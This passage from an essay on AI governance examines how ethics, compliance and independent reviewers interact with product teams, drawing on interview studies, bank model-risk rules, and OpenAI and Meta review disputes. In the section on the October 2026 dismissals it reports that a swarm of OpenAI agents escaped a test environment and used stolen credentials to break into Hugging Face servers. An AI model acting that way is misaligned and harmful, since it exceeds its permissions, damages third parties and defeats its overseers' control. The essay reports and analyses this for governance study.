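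These accounts are consistent and believable, but nearly all of them come from one side. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, and many declined because of non-disclosure agreements or on the advice of company lawyers. People with complaints may have been more willing to risk talking, though the most serious complaints may have made people less willing. Only four of the 25 interviewees worked outside responsible AI. One, a director at a large company, said he had never needed its fairness team because each team had its own standards and ethical problems rarely came up. Academics had criticised that company several times for racial bias in its algorithms. A few more interviews with people like him would have shown whether product managers had good reasons for rejecting some of the advice they were given.

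For *It is currently hodgepodge* (2023), Varanasi and Goyal interviewed 23 people at 10 organisations between April and June 2022, including engineers, data scientists, designers, product managers, policy advisers and auditors. They recruited through an agency rather than from among their friends, but chose people who already worked on responsible AI. All but one worked for an American organisation. Some organisations had rules set by management, and others had practices started by staff. Both arrangements placed burdens on particular roles that kept people from acting on the values they were supposed to uphold. An order from management may therefore not be enough if the people who must carry it out have no time to do so. The study also identified ten "value levers", activities that get colleagues talking about values while they build something, which may make disagreements calmer but don't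 determine who prevails.

*Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) also found that ethics professionals in industry had little formal power over products. They made progress by presenting ethics as a way to prepare for regulation or improve quality. But an ethics lead who always argues that fairness makes the CV ranker better has no argument when a fairer ranker is slightly worse at its job, or when the best advice is not to build it. The most persuasive people may also end up raising only the problems that product managers already want to solve.

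Even paid outsiders can fail to change anything. Ali and colleagues cite a 2022 survey of algorithm auditors in which 80% said they had made recommendations that nobody implemented. An auditor with one ignored recommendation in a whole career would count toward that 80%, so the figure is weak evidence of how often this happens.

### The case for a veto

Some practitioners wanted much stronger powers. After the 2019 interviews, Rakova and colleagues held a workshop at a machine-learning conference, where 13 small groups discussed an imaginary AI company. Several groups said that before trying to make a system fair, a company should ask whether it ought to build the system at all, and stop if not. They wanted many people to have a veto, including individual employees with whistleblower protection, oversight committees, investors and board members, and they wanted no other consideration to overrule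 a decision to stop.

The people at this workshop had chosen to attend a session on responsible AI, and some of them would presumably have held the veto. But they had a point about persuasion, because an ethics team can't stop the product that most needs stopping if every objection depends on a product manager's goodwill.

But if nobody could overrule a veto, the compliance officer who wants to wait at a 1% risk would block many launches worth making. Applicants would lose too if she blocked a fairer replacement for a bad tool. Giving every employee a veto would block even more launches, because among a thousand people someone will usually think a given product is dangerous. A narrower veto looks more workable. The ethics lead might be able to stop the launch if the Spanish test is missing or its result falls below a level the company chose in advance. Her decision could be appealed to a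 board committee, which would have to give its reasons in writing. She could only advise on cases the company had not foreseen.

### Whether binding law has changed anything

Most of this evidence is from interviews in 2019 and 2022, before the AI Act and the American frontier AI laws. The deadlines and possible fines in those laws should make a reviewer harder to ignore.

The evidence that this has happened is thin and indirect. Wang and Groth's 2025 interviews suggest that data staff in Europe take the law seriously but that legal staff have little control between major reviews. At the startup that Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos studied, developers added governance tasks to their schedule because of the AI Act, but customers' deadlines still came first. Many of the earlier ethics staff had not managed to get their work scheduled at all.

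Neither study compared the same company before and after a law took effect. A proper test would also have to wait until after December 2027, when the main duties for high-risk systems begin to apply. While the deadline is distant, a company can treat legal advice as optional, which it couldn't do the week before the rules apply. The law probably also helps some staff more than others. A privacy lawyer can use it to insist on a record of where the CVs came from. It doesn't help an ethicist who thinks nobody should rank applicants for a certain job, because the Act allows companies to sell CV rankers.

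### Independent review

Banks address the problem differently, by giving the job of checking to people who don't depend on the product manager. They usually describe this as three lines of defence. The first line is the people who build and use a system, who are responsible for its risks. The second is risk and compliance staff, who set the rules and challenge the builders' work. The third is internal auditors, who report to the board and check whether the first two lines did their jobs.

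At the CV-ranking company, the data engineer would compare the training data with expected applicants in each country. A model risk analyst in another department would test that comparison, perhaps by drawing her own sample of Spanish applications. A year later, an auditor would ask whether she did this before the launch and what happened to her objections. The arrangement fails if the first line stops looking for faults because it expects the second line to find them, or if the second line does so much of the builders' testing that it is checking its own work.

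SR 11-7, the 2011 guidance on model risk from American bank regulators, described what a good second line needs. It called for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limits and get them corrected. This depends on incentives, competence and influence. Reviewers have better incentives if they work apart from the developers and their pay doesn't depend on the launch. They also need enough technical skill to understand the model, and enough authority and support from senior management for people to act on their findings.

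Many of the people in the interview studies would fail at least one of these conditions. A machine-learning engineer borrowed from a neighbouring team could understand the CV ranker, but if the same vice-president sets his bonus, he has little reason to object. The general counsel has influence but probably can't rerun the test. The ethics staff whom Ali and colleagues interviewed mainly lacked influence, which training in statistics would not have given them.

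The 2011 guidance also said that control staff should have the authority to restrict how a bank uses a model. They could let a bank use a model temporarily before they had finished validating it, but only under other controls, such as a deadline for finishing the validation and limits on use. The CV-ranking company could copy this by allowing a launch in Germany and France while Spain waits. An exception with an end date is much better than the product manager's promise of figures for April, because someone has to act when the date comes.

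Critics of independent review object that the reviewer knows only what the builders tell her. The engineer has worked on the model for a year and knows which tests he ran and dropped, while she has two weeks to read the documents he gives her. He can mislead her without lying, by choosing which results to include. Suppose the ranker's true selection ratio is 0.70, as in the earlier example, meaning it shortlists women at 70% of the men's rate. If he tests it on 20 different batches of 1,000 men and 1,000 women, the measured ratio will vary by chance, with a typical error of about 0.055. The best of the 20 results would usually be around 0.81, above the four-fifths line. If he reports only that result because the other batches had "data problems", a careful reviewer could check every figure in the documents and still approve the ranker.

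The reply is that she shouldn't have to rely on his folder. With access to the raw data and the log of every test, she would see all 20 results and their average of about 0.70. She could also draw a new batch and run the model herself. The company could put the burden of proof on the builders, so that a missing log means no approval. This reply seems right for a CV ranker, which one analyst can test on an ordinary computer in an afternoon. But such checks cost money. A bank can pay for a whole department of validators, while a startup with ten developers would have to hire someone from outside or ask a developer from another product, who may be a friend.

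Independence also limits what a reviewer knows. The colleague who helped build the ranker may be the best person to find a fault in it, and the longer a reviewer stays away from the builders, the less she knows about where to look. To do her job well, she needs someone on the team who will talk to her freely.

### OpenAI's advisers and its decision-makers

Frontier companies have created elaborate review structures. An OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete, for its article *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, that the company had put all its safety governance under a committee called the Safety Advisory Group. Under the April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for dangerous AI abilities, the group recommends safeguards and assesses the remaining risk, but the chief executive or someone he appoints decides whether to deploy the model. The board can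 reverse that decision. In September 2024, OpenAI had said that the board's Safety and Security Committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with a safety concern.

Formally, the specialists advise, the chief executive approves launches, and the board can veto them. This division is reasonable because a chief executive can weigh things that a specialist can't. Its weakness is that the chief executive is also responsible for the company's revenue, and the board gets most of its information from the company.

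Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, can stop work when he wants to. In 2026 he told the journalist Alex Heath that OpenAI's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", meaning they didn't reliably pursue what their developers intended. OpenAI paused the training of its Astra model for two weeks and put a larger training run on hold while it added safeguards, according to Heath's report, which the newsletter thezvi quotes. Two weeks is a long time for a company in a race, so the pause counts against the idea that OpenAI never slows down for safety. It doesn't show that a safety team could have ordered the pause against Altman's wishes.

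David Robinson worked at OpenAI for three and a half years and led the safety reports for 12 of its launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay in *The Atlantic* on 3 October 2026, he announced that he had left and said that AI companies aren't being "nearly careful enough". Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) quotes him as writing that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error". He thought that rushing from one launch to the next left too little room for care. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

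Robinson had seen a dozen launches up close, which makes him a much better witness than most critics. His job was also likely to frustrate him, because whoever writes a launch's safety report has to describe the tests and the remaining risks by release day, even if they think the company shouldn't release the model. His account doesn't show whether slower launches would have prevented any particular harm.

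Robinson wants new models to have "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" (Chen, 2026, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*). He thinks the main problem is culture, but the comparison with nuclear power suggests that culture isn't enough. An American power company can't run a reactor without a licence from a federal regulator, so its safety engineers can warn an impatient manager that the regulator will refuse. Safety staff at an AI company can't give that warning, because no American regulator has to license a frontier model before its release.

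### The October 2026 dismissals

OpenAI had another dispute with its safety staff in the same week. In July 2026, it revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment. The agents had used stolen credentials to break into servers at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to get information for a task. OpenAI brought in METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, to investigate, and METR published its report in late August. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, was METR's technical contact there, and his colleague Mikita Balesni also worked on the investigation.

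OpenAI then dismissed both of them, along with Jasmine Wang, a programme manager on the safety team. The news came out on 1 October. A week later the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, and on 9 October the company defended the dismissals.

OpenAI said it had dismissed the three safety researchers for a "breach of trust" after an investigation found that they had violated clear policies on sensitive information. Its statement, quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI told *Fortune* it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, but didn't disclose the specific reasons or link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face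 incident.

The researchers gave a different explanation for each case. Korbak said OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the company accused her of accessing an executive's email. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that she had this access for recruiting, asked IT to remove it when she no longer needed it, and reported within minutes that she had accidentally opened a sensitive message. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable, so that people can still check a model's reasoning by reading it. He says that senior executives and board members knew about this, that he kept his managers informed, and that he removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting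 safety ahead of its near-term interests.

Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right. A company has to be able to dismiss people who mishandle secrets, and safety staff know some of the most dangerous ones, such as how to get past a model's safeguards. The three also had obvious reasons to present their own conduct well. But OpenAI's account would be easier to believe if it had said which rules they broke. The three say OpenAI was working out its policies for the investigation as it went along. If so, Korbak could have believed he was following normal practice while OpenAI believed he was breaking a rule. The email complaint against Wang has no obvious connection with METR, so contact with METR is less likely to explain all three dismissals.

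The case bears more on the reviewer's need for someone inside the company who will talk than on companies ignoring vetoes, because none of the three is known to have tried to block a particular launch. METR couldn't investigate the incident without help from OpenAI's staff. A contact who might lose his job over a badly judged message will probably check each message with a lawyer or say less, which would leave the reviewer independent but badly informed. Korbak and his two colleagues say the dismissals have already made former coworkers afraid to speak. They are describing other people's feelings from outside the company, although Forlini also found signs of a continuing argument among the staff.

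Korbak and colleagues' most practical request is for OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Written rules would protect both sides, because either could use them to show whether a researcher had complied. They also want OpenAI to keep Altman's 12 September promise to give independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. An evaluator with that access could look up a test log herself and would depend less on any one contact.

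### Whistleblower and audit rules

The law now gives some people in this position limited protection. Under California's SB 53, if employees who work on the most serious safety risks report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or a breach of the act, a frontier developer may not punish them for it. The protection covers reports to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to her dismissal, the company must produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

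METR isn't on that list, so a researcher who tells an outside evaluator about a danger may have no protection under this part of the law, even if the company hired the evaluator to find such dangers. Balesni's conversations with executives could be closer to what the law covers, but he would have to show that he had reported a danger of the required kind, and general work on future commitments might not count. The protection also suits ethics work poorly, because an employee who reports that a product treats women unfairly isn't warning of a catastrophe and would need to rely on other employment laws. In the EU, the AI Act extends general whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of the Act, which could help a compliance officer at the CV-ranking company once the high-risk rules apply.

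Whistleblower protection makes it less risky to object to a launch, but it doesn't give anyone the authority to stop one. It may also make an executive more careful about overruling a reviewer who could take her records to the attorney general. An employee who is fired can still spend years in court while the company keeps selling the model.

The independent audits that Illinois will require from 2028 should make it harder for developers to leave out their safety reviewers. An auditor will check whether the developer followed its own safety framework, so a company that promised a review by its safety group before each release will need to show that the review took place. But the audits are annual, and a frontier company can release several models in a year. If the auditor finds that executives launched one without the promised review, customers may already have been using it for months.

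## What the friction does to AI projects

Suppose the company keeps the CV ranker out of Spain for four weeks, as the compliance officer wanted, while the engineer finishes his tests. The product manager will probably count the delay as a loss, while the compliance officer will count it as a success. The length of the delay doesn't show who is right. A dispute over a launch can end in several ways, some of which look identical in the project's records.

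| Outcome | Example | Evidence that would identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Fault caught before launch | A reviewer finds that the ranker misses capable Spanish applicants, and the engineer corrects it | Test results before and after the correction, and a reason to think the engineer would have missed the fault |
| Justified delay | The launch waits for a test that could have changed the decision | A note, dated before the test, of which result would stop the launch |
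| Needless delay | The finished file waits three weeks for a signature | No change to the product, and no possible finding that would have led to one |
| Review avoided | The product manager registers the ranker as a "CV reader", and legal never sees it | A list of launches that doesn't match the list of reviews |
| Symbolic compliance | The company files a fairness policy and a completed form, and the ranker stays as it was | A comparison of the product and its effects before and after the paperwork |

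Hindsight makes justified delays look needless. If the Spanish test shows that the ranker shortlists 84% of capable Spaniards and 85% of capable Germans, the product manager will say the company waited for nothing. But nobody knew the result beforehand, and 60% for Spaniards would have kept the product out of Spain. A delay is needless, even when the product is faulty, if the vice-president has already decided to launch whatever the test shows, because waiting then protects no one.

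Reviewers can also claim too much credit. The engineer might have found the Spanish fault himself a week later. To measure what its reviewers add, a company could ask the engineers to list every fault they know of before the review begins, then count only the new ones the review finds.

Reviews are easier to judge as a group. Suppose the company launches 40 products a year, a review delays each one by three weeks, and each week of delay costs €50,000 in sales. The reviews then cost 40 × 3 × €50,000 = €6 million. If they catch four serious faults that the engineers would have missed, that is €1.5 million per fault. If three of the four were in the ten products that make decisions about people, reviewing those ten costs €1.5 million, or €500,000 per fault, while the other 30 reviews cost €4.5 million and catch one fault. Most of the delay to those 30 products is probably needless, although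 nobody could have said in advance which of them had the fault.

### Delays in 2025 and 2026

No company seems to publish figures like these, and surveys are a poor substitute. In 2025 the research firm S&P Global Market Intelligence reported that 42% of the companies it surveyed had abandoned most of their AI projects before production, up from 17% a year earlier. Respondents named cost, data privacy and security risks as the main obstacles. But the 42% figure doesn't distinguish projects that a lawyer stopped from those that cost too much or never worked.

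Surveys by vendors deserve more suspicion. A firm that sells AI governance software gains if customers believe poor governance is holding up their projects, while a firm that sells AI models gains if customers blame slow lawyers. Either could get a high figure by asking whether compliance concerns have "ever delayed" a project, since even a delay of a few hours would count.

In August 2025 Microsoft gave customers only a limited preview of Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, instead of launching it fully on its Azure cloud service. Harikrishnan (2025), in *Microsoft Slows Rollout of Elon Musk's Grok 4 AI Model*, attributes the decision to safety concerns after earlier controversies over Grok. Microsoft had added other companies' models more quickly that year. The delay was probably justified, but an outsider can't be sure without knowing which test results worried Microsoft and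 what changed before it offered the model more widely.

The evidence about a delay at Meta is better because a regulator described what changed. Meta planned to train its models on public posts by adult users in the EU. It paused the plan in June 2024 at the request of Ireland's Data Protection Commission and went ahead in May 2025. By then, according to the commission, Meta had given users clearer notices and an easier-to-use objection form. These changes helped users, but it is harder to say whether they justified a delay of almost a year. Privacy campaigners thought Meta should have asked for consent instead.

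### Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India

In 2022 OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint safety board that reviewed new models before deployment. Microsoft tested the unreleased GPT-4 in a new version of its Bing search engine in India before the board had approved it. In a letter to Sam Altman that relied on reporting by *The New York Times*, the American lawmakers Warren and Trahan (2024) wrote that Microsoft first denied the test, then admitted it after a former OpenAI employee spoke out and journalists asked questions.

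OpenAI's directors, who sat on a different board, seem to have heard about the test almost by chance. Windows Central's *Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception*, which summarises an account in *The Wall Street Journal*, reports that an employee told one of the independent directors about the test after a board meeting where Altman hadn't mentioned it. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises the same journalist's work, adds that Altman told the directors in the winter of 2022 that the safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one. Since both summaries rely on one journalist's reporting, they don't confirm each other.

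This is the clearest public example of a company avoiding a review, because it is enough to know that Microsoft ran the test without the board's approval. Whether the test caused harm is much less clear. Fortune (2023) reported that users in India had apparently seen the chatbot's darker side months before it told a *New York Times* columnist that it loved him. But Microsoft told Semafor that it had been testing a chat feature in India since late 2020, using earlier models, so the early complaints may have had nothing to do with GPT-4, and the safety board's review might not have prevented them.

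The reason for the omission isn't public either. The people who ran the test may have thought the board too slow, assumed a small trial didn't count as a deployment, or simply not asked. Each explanation calls for a different remedy. OpenAI also had trouble persuading its partner to slow down. In June 2023, Lokmat Times carried a report that OpenAI had advised Microsoft to be cautious about putting GPT-4 into Bing, and that Microsoft went ahead.

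### GPT-4 Turbo and the lawyers' supposed exemption

A year later, OpenAI's executives disagreed about whether a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, needed the safety board's review. Mira Murati, then the company's chief technology officer, described the dispute in a video deposition that the court played in May 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. She said Altman had told her that the legal department had decided the model didn't need the review, and she answered "No" when asked whether what he said was true.

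Murati testified that she had checked with Jason Kwon, who joined OpenAI as general counsel, and found that what he said and what Altman said "were not the same thing", so she sent the model to the board to be safe (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). Her testimony fits the earlier account in *The Wall Street Journal* that OpenAI's lead counsel had disputed the exemption.

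Musk's lawyer contended instead that Altman released the model without a safety review, Piedmont Exedra reports. He put this to David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side paid $1,500 an hour as an expert on non-profits. Schizer said a board couldn't accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. His opinion assumed the lawyer's facts were right, but Murati's testimony contradicts one of them. If she is correct, the review took place, even though someone had tried to skip it or had misunderstood the lawyers.

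Murati is a fairly strong witness because she was there and told the court that her complaint was about management. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) reports that she had wanted Altman to remain chief executive. However, she now runs a competing company. The memo against Altman that OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever gave to the directors drew on material from Murati, so it doesn't independently support her account. An honest misunderstanding is also possible, since an executive could easily repeat a lawyer's "the rules may not strictly require it" as "legal says we don't need it".

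The dispute may not have been the reason the directors dismissed Altman in November 2023. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the dismissal and concluded that it did not arise from concerns about product safety or security (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI published only a summary of that review.

In this case an executive cited the lawyers as a reason to go faster, whereas engineers usually complain that lawyers slow them down. Murati settled the matter by asking Kwon. A company could require this kind of check by accepting an exemption only when the lawyer who granted it confirms it in writing and gives the reason. This would take the lawyer a few minutes and let an auditor count the exemptions later.

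Even when a review takes place, it may be too short to matter. According to Warren and Trahan's letter, a former OpenAI employee described the safety work on GPT-4o, which the company released in May 2024, as "rushed and not very solid". Comparing a list of launches with a list of reviews would not reveal this problem, because every launch would have a matching review. An outsider would have to know which tests the staff had planned and which they dropped to meet the release date.

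### Meta's automated risk reviews

Meta has tried to reduce friction by having software do much of the reviewing. For years, its staff assessed the risks of new features on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, including risks to privacy and children, and product teams needed their approval before launch. In May 2025 NPR reported, based on internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of these assessments. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and in most cases get an instant decision listing the risks and the conditions for launch. The team itself would then confirm that it had met those conditions.

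Meta said the change would speed up decisions. It said it was automating only low-risk decisions and checking the ones its systems made, while people would still handle new and complex issues. However, the documents showed that the company was also considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. In October 2025 Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation and told staff that better technical controls meant it needed fewer people in some roles.

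Former staff objected. Zvika Krieger, Meta's former director of responsible innovation, told NPR that most product managers and engineers aren't privacy experts and that the company doesn't mainly judge them on privacy. He said such self-assessments had sometimes turned into box-ticking that missed significant risks. He saw room for automation but thought pushing it too far would make the reviews worse. Another former executive, who spoke anonymously, expected more products to launch faster, with less scrutiny and so more risk.

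Meta's reasoning is sound if the low-risk projects are in fact low-risk. In the example of 40 launches, the company spent three-quarters of its review costs on 30 products to find one fault, and software could remove most of the delay those reviews caused. But the questionnaire relies on answers from people who want to launch. The CV ranker's product manager could answer "no" when asked whether it makes decisions about people, because a recruiter makes the final decision. The software would then approve it immediately, and the records would show a completed assessment.

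Meta could find out how often this happens by sending a random sample of the automatic approvals to human reviewers who don't know what the software decided. If they checked 300 and found no serious missed risk, the true rate would probably be below 1%, since a rate of 1% would produce at least one miss in such a sample about 95% of the time. A rate just under 1% could still mean almost 100 bad launches among 10,000. Meta may well have removed both needless delay and useful review, but outsiders can't tell how much of each without a published check of this kind.

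### How compliance becomes symbolic

Lauren Edelman, a sociologist at Berkeley, spent decades studying how American employers responded to civil rights law. In her account, set out most fully in *Working Law* (2016), Congress banned employment discrimination but said little about what employers had to do. Personnel managers and lawyers filled the gap by recommending measures an employer could point to, such as an anti-discrimination policy, an equal opportunity office and a complaints procedure. Other employers copied these measures, partly because having them looked responsible.

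Judges then began to treat the policies and offices as evidence that an employer had obeyed the law, often without asking whether they worked. Edelman called this "legal endogeneity", meaning that the organisations a law is supposed to control help decide what it requires. This can happen without bad faith. A personnel manager may sincerely believe in her complaints procedure, and a judge who can't see the workplace may reasonably rely on its written policies.

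The same sequence could happen with the AI Act's requirement for "sufficiently representative" data. If the CV-ranking company's lawyers recommend a two-page data statement, consultants sell the template to other companies, and a regulator gets used to seeing it, having one may come to count as having representative data. The Act makes part of this process official through its harmonised standards, which staff on loan from companies help to write. But Edelman's theory doesn't imply that every policy is symbolic. A standard that specified how to measure representativeness would leave a company less room to pretend to comply than the Act's own wording does.

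Ari Waldman, a law professor, applied Edelman's ideas to privacy. He interviewed engineers, lawyers and privacy staff in the technology industry and found that privacy barely affected the design of many products. Engineers tended to think of privacy as encryption, or as a notice that somebody else would write. According to Ahlawat and colleagues' summary of his findings, companies kept extensive records and emphasised procedure instead of any particular result for users. Waldman is harshest about the privacy staff, whose work he thinks "ends up serving corporate surveillance interests".

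AI ethics has a similar gap. Ahlawat and colleagues call it "decoupling", a term from organisational theory for high-level policies that don't lead to matching actions. The ethics staff they interviewed had often set up release procedures, documents and technical tools that other teams could reuse, but the direction of the products frequently stayed the same. They cite earlier research that suggests how this can happen. Some machine-learning teams had adapted their systems to produce whichever measures a fairness toolkit offered, even when those measures didn't suit the system. A team working on the CV ranker could do the same by reporting the four-fifths ratio because the software prints it, while ignoring the recruiters' labels.

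### When privacy officers change products

Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan were more hopeful. For *Privacy on the Ground* (2015), they interviewed chief privacy officers and others in the United States, Germany, France, Spain and the United Kingdom. The leading officers, especially in the United States and Germany, had real influence over their companies. They placed privacy staff in the business units, took part in decisions about new products, and asked whether a product was legal and whether it would betray its users' expectations. They also created internal audits and dedicated engineering teams.

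Vague law helped these officers. An American company couldn't satisfy the Federal Trade Commission with a fixed checklist, because the commission could punish any practice it judged unfair or deceptive. Executives therefore needed someone who could predict what regulators, journalists and customers would object to, so they had a reason to invite the privacy officer to the meeting. But in Edelman's account, the same vagueness lets employers define compliance for themselves. The difference may be whether outsiders check more than the paperwork. When executives fear an active regulator and a hostile press, a privacy officer can ask for changes to the product. Without that scrutiny, they have little reason to pay for those changes.

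The two studies of privacy work also drew on interviews with different groups. Bamberger and Mulligan chose officers whom others in the field regarded as leaders, and who had an incentive to describe their programmes as effective. Waldman spoke to people closer to the design work, who might not notice a decision that a privacy officer had changed months before it reached them. Both accounts could be true of the same company if it has an energetic privacy officer at the top and engineers several levels below who have never met her. Neither study compared products before and after the privacy staff got involved, so they explain well how compliance can work or fail but provide little evidence of how often it does either.

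A practical way to test whether the privacy lawyer's work has affected the CV ranker is to ask her which features the company changed or dropped because of it. If she can name three and the engineers remember them too, it probably has, but it may not have if she can only list the assessments she has completed.

### What outsiders can do with the documents

Documents that don't change a product might still help people outside the company to challenge it. Kawakami, Wilkinson and Chouldechova, in *Do Responsible AI Artifacts Advance Stakeholder Goals?*, tested this by interviewing 19 people who inform AI policy and advocacy between July and October 2023. Thirteen came from civil society and six from law and regulation. Participants first described the questions an ideal document would answer, then commented on a real one as they read it. The choices included Microsoft's Transparency Notes, Meta's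 System Cards and Google's Model Cards, which describe a model's performance and limits.

The participants valued the documents but doubted that they did much to protect people. One complaint was that companies wrote them for themselves. A Model Card for face recognition gave accuracy figures, and an attorney said it separated the discussion from the model's uses, "which is where the harms happen". The System Card for Instagram's feed showed only some of the rules for choosing posts. A researcher who read it wanted to see all of them, because she suspected the company had picked harmless ones to show.

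Participants also thought companies published documents for their best models but not for their risky ones. They partly blamed company lawyers, since admitting in writing that a model can cause a particular harm could help someone sue. A careful lawyer may therefore make a document less useful to the people it is supposed to inform. With the CV ranker, she might delete the sentence about capable women whom past recruiters rejected, and the employers who buy the product would never learn about those rejections.

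Even honest disclosure has limits. One attorney who read a Transparency Note for a product that detects emotion in text thought the product's limitations were too serious for a statement about them to be enough. Others feared that warnings move responsibility from the company to the user. A civil society researcher thought companies had rushed out powerful systems with thin documentation that "[gets] the boxes checked".

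Kawakami and colleagues did the research at Microsoft, whose documents were among those discussed. Some people refused to take part in research funded by a technology company, so the sample may lean towards people friendlier to the industry, which makes the criticism more striking. But 16 of the 19 participants were in the United States. They also gave opinions about the documents rather than reporting attempts to use them in a lawsuit or an investigation, so the study can't show whether a Model Card has ever helped anyone win a case.

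They wanted to know who had defined the problem the model was supposed to solve, which measures counted towards staff promotions, and how much the company paid the people who labelled its data. They also wanted to see documents for unfinished models, while advice could still change something, and recognised that companies would need some legal protection before sharing those documents. An engineer could write down most of this information in an afternoon, but would probably need legal approval to publish it.

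### The argument that friction protects people

Defenders of friction can argue as follows:

1. People who build a system tend to underrate some of the harm it could do to others.
2. Separate reviewers can see some of that harm.
3. The reviewers can get the builders to act before launch.
4. The harm they prevent matters more than the time they take.

The first premise can hold even if most engineers don't want to harm anyone. The developers at the startup that held the governance workshop already looked for risks while debugging, before they had a formal process. But the engineer who built the CV ranker could run every test he knew and still get 92.5% accuracy, because his test data contained the same recruiters' mistakes as his training data. Rewards for shipping then give him little reason to look further. The premise is well supported for harm to people outside the test data, but much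 weaker for ordinary faults, which annoy customers and which builders have good reason to fix.

Not every reviewer will see what the engineer missed. A lawyer could find the 92.5% reassuring and approve the launch. The second premise holds only for review teams with someone who knows to ask where the labels came from. That knowledge is part of what bank regulators meant by "effective challenge".

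The third premise is the weakest. Many of the ethics staff in the interview studies had no power except persuasion, and Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India even though it had a safety board to review the model. A defender of the argument can reply that these failures show reviewers need more authority. That may be right, but the argument then supports a kind of review that many companies don't have. Nobody has published the figures needed to test the fourth premise.

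Even if all four premises hold, they support having separate reviewers, not the friction itself. Some friction comes from confusion over who is checking what, and clearing that up would not reduce anyone's protection. The rest is real disagreement between people with different duties, such as whether four weeks of sales are worth more than a test of the Spanish data. A company can make that disagreement quicker and more polite, but one side has probably stopped doing its job if the disagreement disappears altogether.

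### The argument that friction does harm

Critics of friction start from the reviewers' weaknesses:

1. Many reviewers know too little about AI to tell a serious fault from a trivial one.
2. They therefore hold up useful products for poor reasons.
3. People who would have benefited lose out while they wait.
4. Product teams learn to avoid review, and those with the riskiest products have the most to gain by avoiding it.

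The first premise has some support, since half the respondents to the IAPP's 2024 survey named poor understanding of AI as an obstacle to governing it. Specialists also have trouble understanding it. In a deposition that Lopatto (2026) followed for *The Verge*, Toner compared making AI models to alchemy and said the safety board's methods had become "somewhat less slapdash" over time. The builders had no reliable test either, which partly helps the case for review, but waiting for a test is hard to justify if it can't distinguish a safe model from a dangerous one.

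It is less clear whether reviewers' ignorance causes needless delay. A reviewer who doesn't understand a model may block it out of caution, or may approve it because the engineer sounds confident. Mistaken approvals don't delay the project, so product teams will remember the mistaken blocks much better.

The third premise deserves more attention than it usually gets. Suppose 1,000 women apply each week, and an improved ranker would shortlist 255 of them instead of the recruiters' 210. A four-week delay would keep 180 women, 45 a week, off the shortlists. Reviewers rarely hear from these women, who don't know what they missed. But the company can't know that the figure is 255 until someone has tested the ranker on reliable labels, and product teams complain about that sort of test. The premise is more a reason to test quickly, and to ask how bad the current process is, than to skip the test.

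The argument depends most on the fourth premise. If it is true, stricter review can make things worse. Suppose a thorough review catches 80% of the serious faults in the products it covers, but teams whose products contain 30% of all serious faults avoid it. The company catches 0.80 × 0.70 = 56% of the faults. If a lighter review catches only 60% of the faults in the products it covers, but teams avoid it for products containing just 5% of the faults, the company catches 0.60 × 0.95 = 57%. If teams avoided the thorough review for products containing half the faults, the company would catch only 40%.

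There isn't much evidence that this happens. The GPT-4 test in India and the dispute over GPT-4 Turbo both involved skipping a review, or trying to, but nobody has shown that the safety board's slowness or incompetence was the reason. Companies racing to release products would want to skip even a fast, expert review. Krieger's account of box-ticking at Meta suggests that lighter review can also fail, because a team can complete a self-assessment without seriously assessing anything.

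A company can also make the review harder to avoid without making it less thorough. If its release software blocked any product without a review number, and only 5% of faults were in products that still avoided review, the thorough review would catch 0.80 × 0.95 = 76% of all faults. The software wouldn't stop a product manager from registering the ranker as a CV reader, so the company would still have to check a sample of the descriptions against the products.
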